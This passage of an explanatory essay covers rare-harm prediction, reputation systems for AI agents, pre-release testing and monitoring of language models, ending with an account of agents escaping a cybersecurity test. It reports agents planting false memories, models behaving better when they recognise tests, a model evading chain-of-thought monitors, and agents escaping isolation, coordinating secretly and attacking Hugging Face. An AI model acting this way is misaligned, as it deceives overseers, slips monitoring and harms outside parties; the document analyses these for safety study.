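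Explosions like the one at Texas City are too rare for this kind of test. Suppose a plant with good audits explodes once in 1,000 years on average and a plant with bad audits once in 200 years. In 1,000 plant-years of data on each kind, researchers would expect one explosion at plants with good audits and five at plants with bad audits. Even if audit results were unrelated to explosions, six explosions would split at least that unevenly about 22 percent of the time. The United States has about 130 refineries, so collecting even this much data would take about 15 years.

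Companies can test audits against leaks instead, because leaks are more common. They then have to assume that whatever predicts leaks also predicts explosions.

### When most alarms are false

When a harm is rare, most of the alarms from even a very good test can be false. Suppose 1 actor in 10,000 will betray someone who trusts them, and a test catches 90 percent of future betrayers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million actors, 100 are future betrayers. The test flags 90 of them, along with 9,999 of the other 999,900 actors. Only 90 of the 10,089 actors flagged, or about 0.9 percent, are future betrayers.

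This assumed test is far better than the methods in the experiments above. It is 90 times as likely to flag a future betrayer as to flag anyone else, whereas the students in Frank's experiment were about 3.7 times as likely to suspect a defector as a cooperator. Being flagged raises an actor's probability of betrayal from 0.01 percent to 0.89 percent, but the test still flags more than 100 harmless actors for each real betrayer it catches.

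The US National Research Council did a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It assumed that 10 of 10,000 government employees were spies and that the polygraph was more accurate than it probably is in screening. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, nearly 1,600 loyal employees would fail it. If they set it to protect loyal employees, only about 40 would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

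A second test can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Another test of the same quality would flag 81 of the 90 remaining betrayers and about 100 of the 9,999 remaining harmless actors, so about 45 percent of the actors flagged by both tests would be betrayers. But two tests that both react to sudden debt would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second would add little. The accuracy of such tests is also hard to measure. To measure the catch rate on 100 real betrayers, researchers would have to test about a million actors and then wait to see which ones betrayed someone.

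Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on what the response costs. A 0.89 percent chance of losing $20,000 is an expected loss of $178. A $20 check is worth buying if it would prevent more than about one in nine of those thefts. But giving up the purchase would be a mistake if the item is worth $1,000 more to the buyer than its price.

### Signs stop working when actors know about them

These calculations assume that the test stays as accurate once it is in use, but its use gives actors a reason to change their behaviour. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines this problem in American subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. Lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, who could see a borrower's credit score but not everything the lender could find out, such as how secure the borrower's job was.

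Lenders therefore paid less attention to facts that investors couldn't see. Later borrowers were riskier than earlier ones with the same reported characteristics. A statistical model fitted to the earlier loans then predicted too few defaults among the later ones, which could happen even if every credit score was genuine. The underprediction was worst where the unreported facts mattered most.

Signs that are much harder for imitators to produce than for honest people should stay reliable longer, but only while that difference lasts. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an evolutionary arms race between reading others' intentions and disguising one's own. The two abilities could stay evenly matched, or one could pull ahead. Manson and colleagues raise a related objection to Frank's theory, that evolution would favour any cheat who could easily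 produce the same honest expressions.

A marketplace could slow this down by keeping its warning signs secret, but then an honest seller it flagged couldn't find out why or correct a mistake.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

Acting on a correct warning can also remove the evidence that it was correct. If the marketplace blocks all 10,089 sellers that its test flags, none of them will steal there. The result would be the same if the test were worthless and none of them had ever meant to steal.

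Past records can even make a sign of danger look like a sign of safety. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a statistical model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to send asthmatic patients home would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive.

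The marketplace could find out how good its test is by letting a random sample of flagged sellers trade. If it let 1,000 of them trade, it should expect about nine to steal. At $20 per theft, buyers would lose about $180, and the experiment would be well worth doing. At $20,000 per theft, they would lose about $180,000, and nobody could justify the experiment if the harm were a death.

A safer way is to look for evidence of preparation. If the marketplace asks flagged sellers to show their items and many of them don't have any, the test is probably identifying thieves. Similarly, police who stop a bombing can confirm the warning by finding the bomb. This works less well for betrayals that need no preparation, such as keeping a payment.

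Some warnings help cause the harm they predict. Depositors who hear that a bank may fail will rush to withdraw their money, and even a sound bank can fail as a result. The warning then looks correct, although the bank might have survived without it.

### Acting before anyone has done wrong

Even a perfect warning would raise a moral problem, because the person it concerns hasn't done anything yet. The philosopher Christopher New argued in *Time and Punishment* (1992) that "prepunishment", or punishing someone before the crime, need not be unjust. He imagined a driver who is going to break the speed limit and whom the police won't be able to punish afterwards. The usual objection, that nobody can be sure the driver will speed, is about our knowledge. If the police knew it beyond reasonable doubt, New argued, the driver would deserve the punishment, and its timing shouldn't matter.

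Saul Smilansky disagreed with New in *The Time to Punish* (1994). He argued that the driver is innocent until he speeds, and that respecting him as a person means leaving him the chance to change his mind, even at the last moment. New's defenders can answer that knowing what the driver will do doesn't force him to do it, so he still has that chance but won't take it. The dispute is over whether people can deserve punishment for what they will do, or only for what they have done.

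Smilansky later used prepunishment to challenge compatibilism, the view that people can be morally responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. In *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007), he argued that compatibilists have no principled reason to reject prepunishment, because on their view a future crime could be as certain as a past one. He took this as a reason to doubt that compatibilism fits ordinary morality as well as its supporters think.

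No test described above comes close to the certainty that New's argument requires. In the base-rate example, more than 99 percent of the flagged actors would never have betrayed anyone, so punishing them would be unjust on either view.

Refusing to trust someone, however, is different from punishing them. Punishment deliberately makes a person suffer and expresses blame. A buyer who asks for an inspection does neither, and no seller has a right to be paid $20,000 in advance by a stranger. The seller also keeps the chance to act well that Smilansky wanted to protect. A rule requiring inspections for every payment above $10,000 would be even easier to defend, because it doesn't single anyone out.

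The distinction between precaution and punishment matters less when a refusal does serious harm. People who lose a security clearance often lose their job, and someone whom every bank turns down because of the same score may be worse off than if a court had fined them. The more a precaution harms someone, the stronger the evidence for it should be, and the more important it is that they can see and challenge that evidence.

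Some of the signs that are hardest to fake are also the most unfair to use. Spence distinguished signals, which people can change, from "indices" such as race and sex, which they can't. Manson and colleagues report that students who grew up in wealthier zip codes were more likely to cooperate, so a childhood address was a better sign than crossed arms. But nobody can change where they grew up, so a lender who used addresses this way would turn down honest people because their parents couldn't afford to live in a wealthier neighbourhood. An inspection is fairer because any seller who has the item can pass it.

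## Does reputation work for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending emails or making payments, with little or no human approval of each step. Suppose a company's agent pays 1,000 invoices averaging $20 without a mistake, and then an invoice for $20,000 arrives. All the earlier doubts about the online seller apply here too. A new doubt is that the system paying this invoice may not be the one that paid the other 1,000.

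### One name, many parts

Most current agents run on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set in training. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes the parts around the model: written instructions, permission to use certain tools, a memory that usually sits in an outside database, and software that connects everything. The operator, the person or company running the agent, can change any of these without changing the agent's name.

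The operator might switch to a different company's model, or the model's provider might update it without telling anyone. Editing one line of the instructions could turn a cautious bill-payer into a hasty one. A new permission could let an agent send payments that it used to only draft. Outsiders can sometimes alter the agent's memory too. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98.2 percent success, using only queries. A false memory that a supplier has changed its bank account could be enough to misdirect the $20,000.

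People and companies also change while keeping the same name, as the seller account that was sold and the Texas City refinery showed. But a company needs months or years to replace its staff, while an operator can replace an agent's model overnight without a visible trace. If that happens tonight, the agent's Beta score will still be 1,001/1,002 tomorrow morning. The temporal gap will be only a few hours, but the score will be based on the conduct of a different system.

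### The case against reputation

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation can't work for such agents at all. They describe reputation as a loop in which a community observes an actor's conduct and rewards or punishes it, which changes what the actor does next. This loop requires eight conditions. The actor must keep the same identity, behave consistently and deal with the community repeatedly. Both sides must remember what happened, and third parties must be able to observe it. Losing reputation must hurt the actor, getting a new identity must be difficult or expensive, and other actors must learn from seeing someone punished.

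They think four features of language-model agents break these conditions. An agent is a collection of replaceable parts, so its name doesn't refer to anything fixed. Its personality is also easy to change. In one experiment they cite, assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Its weights stay the same while it is in use, so a punishment changes nothing except notes that the operator can delete. Copying an agent also takes almost no effort, which makes the problem of easily obtained new names about as bad as it can be.

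The paper's title compares these agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, whose shifting identities have long made it hard for courts to assign responsibility. Silent updates, in the paper's words, make reputation "a lagging indicator of a behaviorally different entity". This is worse than the lag in earlier sections, where news about a seller came late but still described that seller.

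Attackers can also exploit reputation. An agent can complete thousands of small jobs at machine speed, build a good record in hours, and then sacrifice that record to cheat on one valuable job. Or someone can imitate a trusted agent by studying its answers, modify the imitation, and benefit from its resemblance to the original. Hu and colleagues would therefore constrain agents in advance instead of relying on reputation.

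### A public register of agents

Developers have been building reputation systems for agents anyway. The best-documented one uses Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard that would let agents from different organisations find and choose one another without prior trust. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote it, according to a developer guide by Singh (2026).

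The standard has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores the scores clients give agents, with labels for what each score measures. The Validation Registry is meant to record whether an independent checker confirmed the agent's work, for example by repeating it.

An agent's number is a token that its owner can sell or point at a different file. The ratings stay with the number, so someone could buy a good reputation without earning it, much as a fraudster might buy an established seller's account.

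In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the first two registries on three blockchains, from their launch in early 2026 to May 13. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. They found no working Validation Registry, the part of the standard that would have checked agents' work, on any of the three blockchains. Only 3 percent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had both a valid description file and a declared service. Most of the others were placeholders.

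The ratings were in a worse state:

| Finding by Xiong and colleagues | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings with no proof of payment and no link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

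A rating without proof of payment could still come from a real client. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the type of digital-dollar transfer that agents there use for payments, and only 6.2 percent had. Clients who used a free service or paid another way would also fail this test, but they seem unlikely to make up most of the other 93.8 percent.

Faking a good reputation typically costs the same as the amounts in the table, because one more perfect score would lift the median agent's average to 90 out of 100. Ruining a reputation can be just as cheap, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero.

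To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to whoever first put money into it, and flagged reviewers with a common source. This could catch innocent people, since a company might fund accounts for unrelated customers. But some of the reviewing is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of those accounts never did anything afterwards. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the ratings there, and rated only 312 agents.

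The fake reviewers' aim is less clear. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. Little money was at stake, too. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received 70 cents, although that is still 259 times the cost of a fake rating. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether any client lost money.

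A client should not have relied on these scores. But the study is weaker evidence that reputation can't work for AI agents, because none of these failures depends on the rated party being an AI. A website that let anyone rate plumbers for a fraction of a cent, without hiring one, would also fill up with fake reviews. The remedies that Xiong and colleagues propose would work just as well for plumber ratings: tie each rating to a payment, use the median instead of the average, and limit the influence of reviewers who share a source of money.

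### More careful designs

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a reputation system designed to avoid some of these problems. It separates an agent's reputation, which is its public history, from the level of trust each client requires for a given task. An agent with a weak reputation would work under a spending cap and close supervision, while one with a strong reputation would get more freedom. Because an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs, the paper suggests replacing the single score with signed certificates for particular skills.

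This would stop an agent with 1,000 small payments from looking qualified for every job, but an agent could still behave well only until it had earned a higher spending cap, as Sobel's enemy does.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate record, or "card", for each type of work, which also shows how thoroughly the results were checked. In its example, a client is choosing between two agents for a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security tasks. The second has completed 30 security audits, checked by human experts, with an 85 percent success rate. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent, while the cards favour the second.

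The client can use the cards to pick the better candidate, but might still hesitate. An 85 percent success rate means that about one audit in seven fell short, and with only 30 audits the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent. Chishti and colleagues would also make agents post collateral. Their paper proposes a design but doesn't test it.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working system in which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn uses a version of the Beta score in which each rating loses half its weight every three days. After a month without new ratings, an agent's score is back near the neutral 0.5. Cairn also reports how much evidence lies behind each score, so clients can tell an unknown agent from a mediocre one.

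Fast forgetting helps with silent updates, but the score still takes time to fall. Suppose an agent receives 100 ratings a day, all perfect, until an update makes it fail at everything. Its score under Cairn's formula would fall to 0.5 after three days, by which time it would have failed 300 clients. The CUSUM chart described earlier would have raised an alarm at the fourth failure, so a client would do better to use both the chart and the score.

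In Chard and colleagues' simulations, Cairn caught 95 percent of agents that answered correctly at first and then always gave wrong answers. Once caught, these agents got little work, so their bad ratings faded until other agents tried them again and caught them again. Cairn also depended on most raters being honest. When nearly half the agents gave everyone else the lowest score, it began to classify nearly all the honest agents as untrustworthy. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 percent of the ratings on Base, so Cairn's formula alone could not have fixed the scores there.

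Chard and colleagues also tried Cairn on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model rated three comments by each of 5,000 active agents, and the ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' popularity on the site, which is a good reason not to treat popularity as a sign of quality. Nobody checked whether the agents with better ratings behaved better afterwards, so the trial doesn't show that the ratings predict later behavior.

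### What should the record belong to?

If clients can learn too little from a name about what is behind it, they could attach the record to something else, such as the model version. Most of the agents in a 2025 index cited by Hu and colleagues run on three families of models, so clients of many agents could pool their experience of each version. They would know when a supplier had replaced the model if the supplier or operator disclosed it. But the same model can behave very differently with other instructions or tools, and clients couldn't learn from the model's good record that the operator of the bill-paying agent had removed its spending limit.

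Hu and colleagues discuss a stricter option called configuration binding, in which the operator would cryptographically tie the agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation, so the operator could not update the agent silently.

Deciding what counts as a change is difficult. If memory counts, an agent that writes a note in its memory after each invoice would lose its record every time. But if the binding leaves out memory, an attacker can plant a false note without triggering a reset. Frequent resets also keep records short. If the operator updates the agent every week and it pays 1,000 invoices a week, no version has more than 1,000 clean payments, and the rule of three can't show that its failure rate is below 0.3 percent. An operator might also put off fixing a security flaw to avoid losing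 a good record.

Clients would also need proof that the version running is the one with the good record. Tomašev and colleagues suggest running sensitive tasks on secure hardware that can confirm to the client, before it sends any data, that nobody has modified the agent's code. The client would know that the code was unchanged, but not whether it was safe.

The third candidate is a legally accountable operator. A company keeps its record when it updates its agents, and it can lose customers, pay damages or be taken to court, so it has a reason to test a new version before releasing it. The company's record is weaker evidence about the new version, because a company with ten reliable agents can unknowingly release an unreliable eleventh. The operator must also be hard to replace, so a shell company with no assets offers little more assurance than a free account.

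Agents complicate accountability when they hire other agents. Suppose a client's agent, A, hires agent B, which passes part of the work to C, and C ruins it. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, the client claims its losses from B's operator, which then tries to recover them from C's operator. They also propose points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. The client then needs to know only whether B's operator can pay, which is much easier to check than the record of every agent B might hire.

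A record for the model version or the configuration helps clients notice that the actor has changed, and an accountable operator has a reason to care about the consequences. But none of these extends the record to situations the agent hasn't faced, such as paying a $20,000 invoice, even if the agent is unchanged and its company is solvent.

### Prediction without punishment

Hu and colleagues call reputation "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents. That claim seems too strong, because reputation both discourages misconduct and helps people predict what an actor will do, and their argument about punishment applies mainly to the first. Reviews of kettles, for example, help people choose one that won't leak, even though the threat of a bad review has no effect on a kettle.

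Fixed weights make prediction easier in one respect, because an agent that can't learn from punishment also can't become bored, resentful or greedy over the years. It can still react differently to a $20,000 invoice than to a $20 one, and its behaviour can shift within a long conversation. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that some kinds of conversation make a model drift from its usual character about seven times as fast. But if the agent's record comes from similar conversations, it already includes that drift.

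In reply to a similar objection, Hu and colleagues say that marketplace goods don't change after purchase and that their manufacturers are liable for defects. That is a fair explanation of why product reviews work, but a fixed configuration could give an agent much of the same stability, and a named operator could be held liable. Hu and colleagues also accept that the RepuNet reputation system worked for simulated agents with lasting identities and stable configurations, and they regard this as confirming that reputation works when its conditions hold. Their argument against relying on reputation is therefore strongest for agents known only by name on an open network, where nobody knows what is running or who runs it.

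They also cite a proof that no useful reputation system can resist fake identities if it treats all identities alike. But a marketplace can treat them differently by counting only ratings from customers who have paid and whose identity it has checked.

Punishment can fall on an AI agent's operator. Hu and colleagues agree that this works for today's commercial services, which have identifiable operators, but they expect it to fail in two stages. First, as chains of agents get longer, the nearest human will take the blame for things they barely understood or controlled. Later, some agents will have no human behind them. Hu and colleagues point to agents on blockchains that already control their own money.

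The first stage is a serious problem, though contracts like those Tomašev and colleagues propose would help by settling in advance who pays. In the second stage there is nobody to punish, but clients don't have to hire an agent that has no operator, just as the company doesn't have to hire an anonymous bookkeeper. The existing examples don't show whether such agents will become common enough to be hard to avoid.

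### Thousands of copies

Copying also makes evidence faster to gather. A human bookkeeper might take years to pay 300,000 invoices. If an operator runs 10,000 copies of one fixed version of an agent and each pays one $20 invoice a day, they will pay 300,000 invoices in a month. If all the payments go well, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.001 percent on the failure rate.

That calculation treats the payments as independent, but payments by identical copies are not. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool them all. Tomašev and colleagues warn that dependence on a few underlying models could cause many agents to fail together.

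Suppose each payment has a 0.1 percent chance of going to a thief. If the copies fail independently, about ten payments go to thieves every day, costing $200, and the operator finds out almost immediately. Now suppose that on one day in 1,000, a fraudster sends every copy a fake invoice that fools them all. The average loss is still $200 a day, but the operator loses $200,000 on that one day and nothing on the others.

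In the second case, the version has a 97 percent chance of getting through its first month without a failure. Its record would then show 300,000 clean payments and suggest a failure rate at least 100 times lower than the true one. But for this danger the record contains only 30 observations, one for each day, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on the daily chance of disaster at about 10 percent. Running another 10,000 copies would double both the number of clean payments and the loss on a bad day, but the operator would still have only 30 days of evidence.

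## Can tests and monitoring show what an AI system will do next?

Before an agent pays real invoices, its operator can have it pay fake ones, including some for $20,000. The buyer in the marketplace had no way to watch the seller handle a large payment, but an operator can run this test a thousand times without risking any money. The results resemble a leading signal because they come before the agent is in use, but they are still a record of what it did in an artificial setting. The operator has to infer what it will do in a real one.

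That inference depends on the system in use being the one that was tested, which it may not be after a silent update. The fake invoices also have to resemble real ones, and there must be enough of them to reveal a rare failure. The agent has to behave the same way whether or not it recognises the test, and whoever marks the results must be able to tell good conduct from bad.

### Forecasting from near misses

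Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but a released model may answer billions a day. If a model answers 1,000 test prompts safely, by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3 million failures in a billion answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the probability that it will produce a harmful answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that usually produces a refusal may occasionally produce a harmful answer. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but this method counts it as a near miss.

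They then forecast how bad the worst prompt will be when there are many more prompts. Let p be the highest elicitation probability to expect among n prompts. The method assumes that

−ln(p) = c × n^(−k)

and estimates the constants c and k from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest of many values, gives reasons to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

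Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest probability (p) of a harmful answer is 1 percent and the tenth highest is 0.01 percent. The tenth highest of 1,000 is roughly what we would expect the highest of 100 to be. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 has therefore halved −ln(p), which is the same as taking the square root of p. If the pattern continues, the developer can predict from this test that the worst prompt among 10,000 will have a 10 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst among 100,000 a 32 percent chance.

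Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models with prompts asking for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is still a wide margin, since the forecast for a true probability of 5 percent could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50 percent. Their method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

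Jones and colleagues also gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When the test had found no instructions that made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that these answers might not match what a model does in open-ended work.

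The test prompts and the later prompts in these experiments came from the same source, so they were exchangeable by design. The deployments were simulated and at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and real users find new uses for a model, so the forecasts may be less accurate after a release.

### Replaying real conversations

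A developer can make a test more realistic by building it from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does this. OpenAI takes a real conversation with an older model, deletes that model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the rates of misbehaviour with those from the test.

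OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used replayed conversations to forecast how often a model would misbehave. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 15 cases per 100,000, the actual rate might be 10. Replaying conversations also worked better than OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the usual test.

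But assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one also worked well. For GPT-5.4, the replays gave a better forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and their average score was no better. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these large changes, which a forecast of no change can never predict. But they can't know before the release which cases these will be, so they still have to decide whether to believe a predicted jump.

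The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The replayed conversations were real, but Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the software they used for the replays and the software that ran the product.

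The method is also likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays.

Agents are harder to replay than chats because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then asked a model to tell the real session from the simulated one. It chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time at first, and 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance, once the simulator could use the original session, the code and past tool responses.

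### When a model recognises a test

A realistic setting matters partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The ability to recognise tests is known as evaluation awareness. Suppose an agent diverts 10 percent of large payments when it sees no sign of a test, and none when it does. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, it will divert, on average, only one test payment in 1,000. An operator who ran 1,000 tests would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no theft.

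In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found evidence that models can behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding what it had done. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions while a lack of it increased them. They therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

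Newer measurements suggest that AI systems can easily recognise most conventional tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete sessions and asked whether each was a test or real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9 percent of the sessions in every group of conventional tests. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests. It seemed to base most of its judgments on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

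A model that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. References to a possible alignment test (a test of whether the model acts as its developers intend) appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 26.8 percent of sessions designed to elicit scheming, 1.2 percent of tests for cheating on tasks, and 0.018 percent of real conversations.

Replaying ordinary conversations avoids most of these clues, but ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something disastrous. A tester can add a tempting $20,000 payment to a realistic session, but the more unusual the temptation, the more likely the model is to treat it as a test.

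### Reading the reasoning before the act

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. A monitor, usually another model, can read this text and stop a harmful act before it happens. If an agent writes that it will redirect a $20,000 payment to a different account, the operator doesn't need to infer its plan from past payments.

Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on that reasoning revealing what the model is about to do. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". Williams and colleagues explain that future models' reasoning might be harder to read or leave out important steps, and that models might learn to obscure their intentions.

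The Stack quotes the safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as reporting "a substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid its monitors in adversarial tests, the model sometimes succeeded.

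OpenAI also concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The graders in Williams and colleagues' study read the models' reasoning to detect misaligned actions. If the graders in OpenAI's simulation did the same, Astra could have received fewer flags because its reasoning revealed less. Suppose each model misbehaved in 100 tasks. If the graders caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's, Astra would have half as many flags without behaving any better.

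This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to make unauthorised transactions or destroy data in realistic workplace tests, and a grader can see those actions without reading the model's reasoning. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, so which model looks safer depends on the situation the testers choose.

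Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a model's internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more work before writing anything down. Safety experts who objected feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They weren't necessarily claiming that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard.

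### Measuring activity inside the model

Even if a model's reasoning leaves out its plans, researchers might find traces of them in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They can train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on activations from honest and deceptive answers, then use it to score new answers for deception.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested whether probes can detect deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then applied them to more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. When set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones. If deception is rare, most flags would still be false alarms, but a developer could use them to choose which sessions to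 examine more closely.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes promising but not yet a robust defence. Researchers need examples they know are deceptive, so they usually instruct a model to deceive or put it in a situation that encourages deception. A model that deceives for some other reason might produce different activations. Lies are also difficult to distinguish from honest mistakes, because both produce false statements and the difference lies in what the model represented as true.

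Developers already use activations for an easier task than detecting deception. OpenAI added activation-based classifiers to GPT-5.6 to detect people using the model for cyberattacks. An investigator can usually check such an alarm by reading the conversation, but the text may not show whether the model was deceiving anyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

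OpenAI's technical report shows that agents had been doing similar things for two months:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in training had a task that needed online files it couldn't reach, and tried unsuccessfully to break out through a server that supplied software. |
| May 12–13 | Agents began leaving notes for one another on that server. |
| About May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the server. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
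| June 26–27 | Agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the server. An alarm led staff to the run, but they advised that it didn't need to be stopped. |
| July 4–6 | The server failed. Staff discovered the takeover, removed the agents' access and closed the routes they had found. |
| July 7–8 | Cybersecurity tests resumed. A day later, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board. |
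| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |

Unlike the buyer of the $20,000 item, OpenAI therefore had a record of misconduct in nearly the same conditions. In May and in July, agents with tasks they couldn't complete looked for a way out through the same kind of server. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 remain unsolved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The early July repairs closed particular routes but left the agents with the same unsolved tasks and the same tendency to look for a way around them.

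The agents' reasoning also contained warning signs. OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from training and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training progressed, and that some of this behaviour had been rewarded. METR found that agents had joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Reading this reasoning earlier could have helped, but OpenAI found most of the evidence only afterwards.

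Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know how significant the message board was. As with Texas City, the investigators already knew the outcome when they looked for signs of it. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test sessions, but its report doesn't establish how often similar behaviour led to nothing serious.

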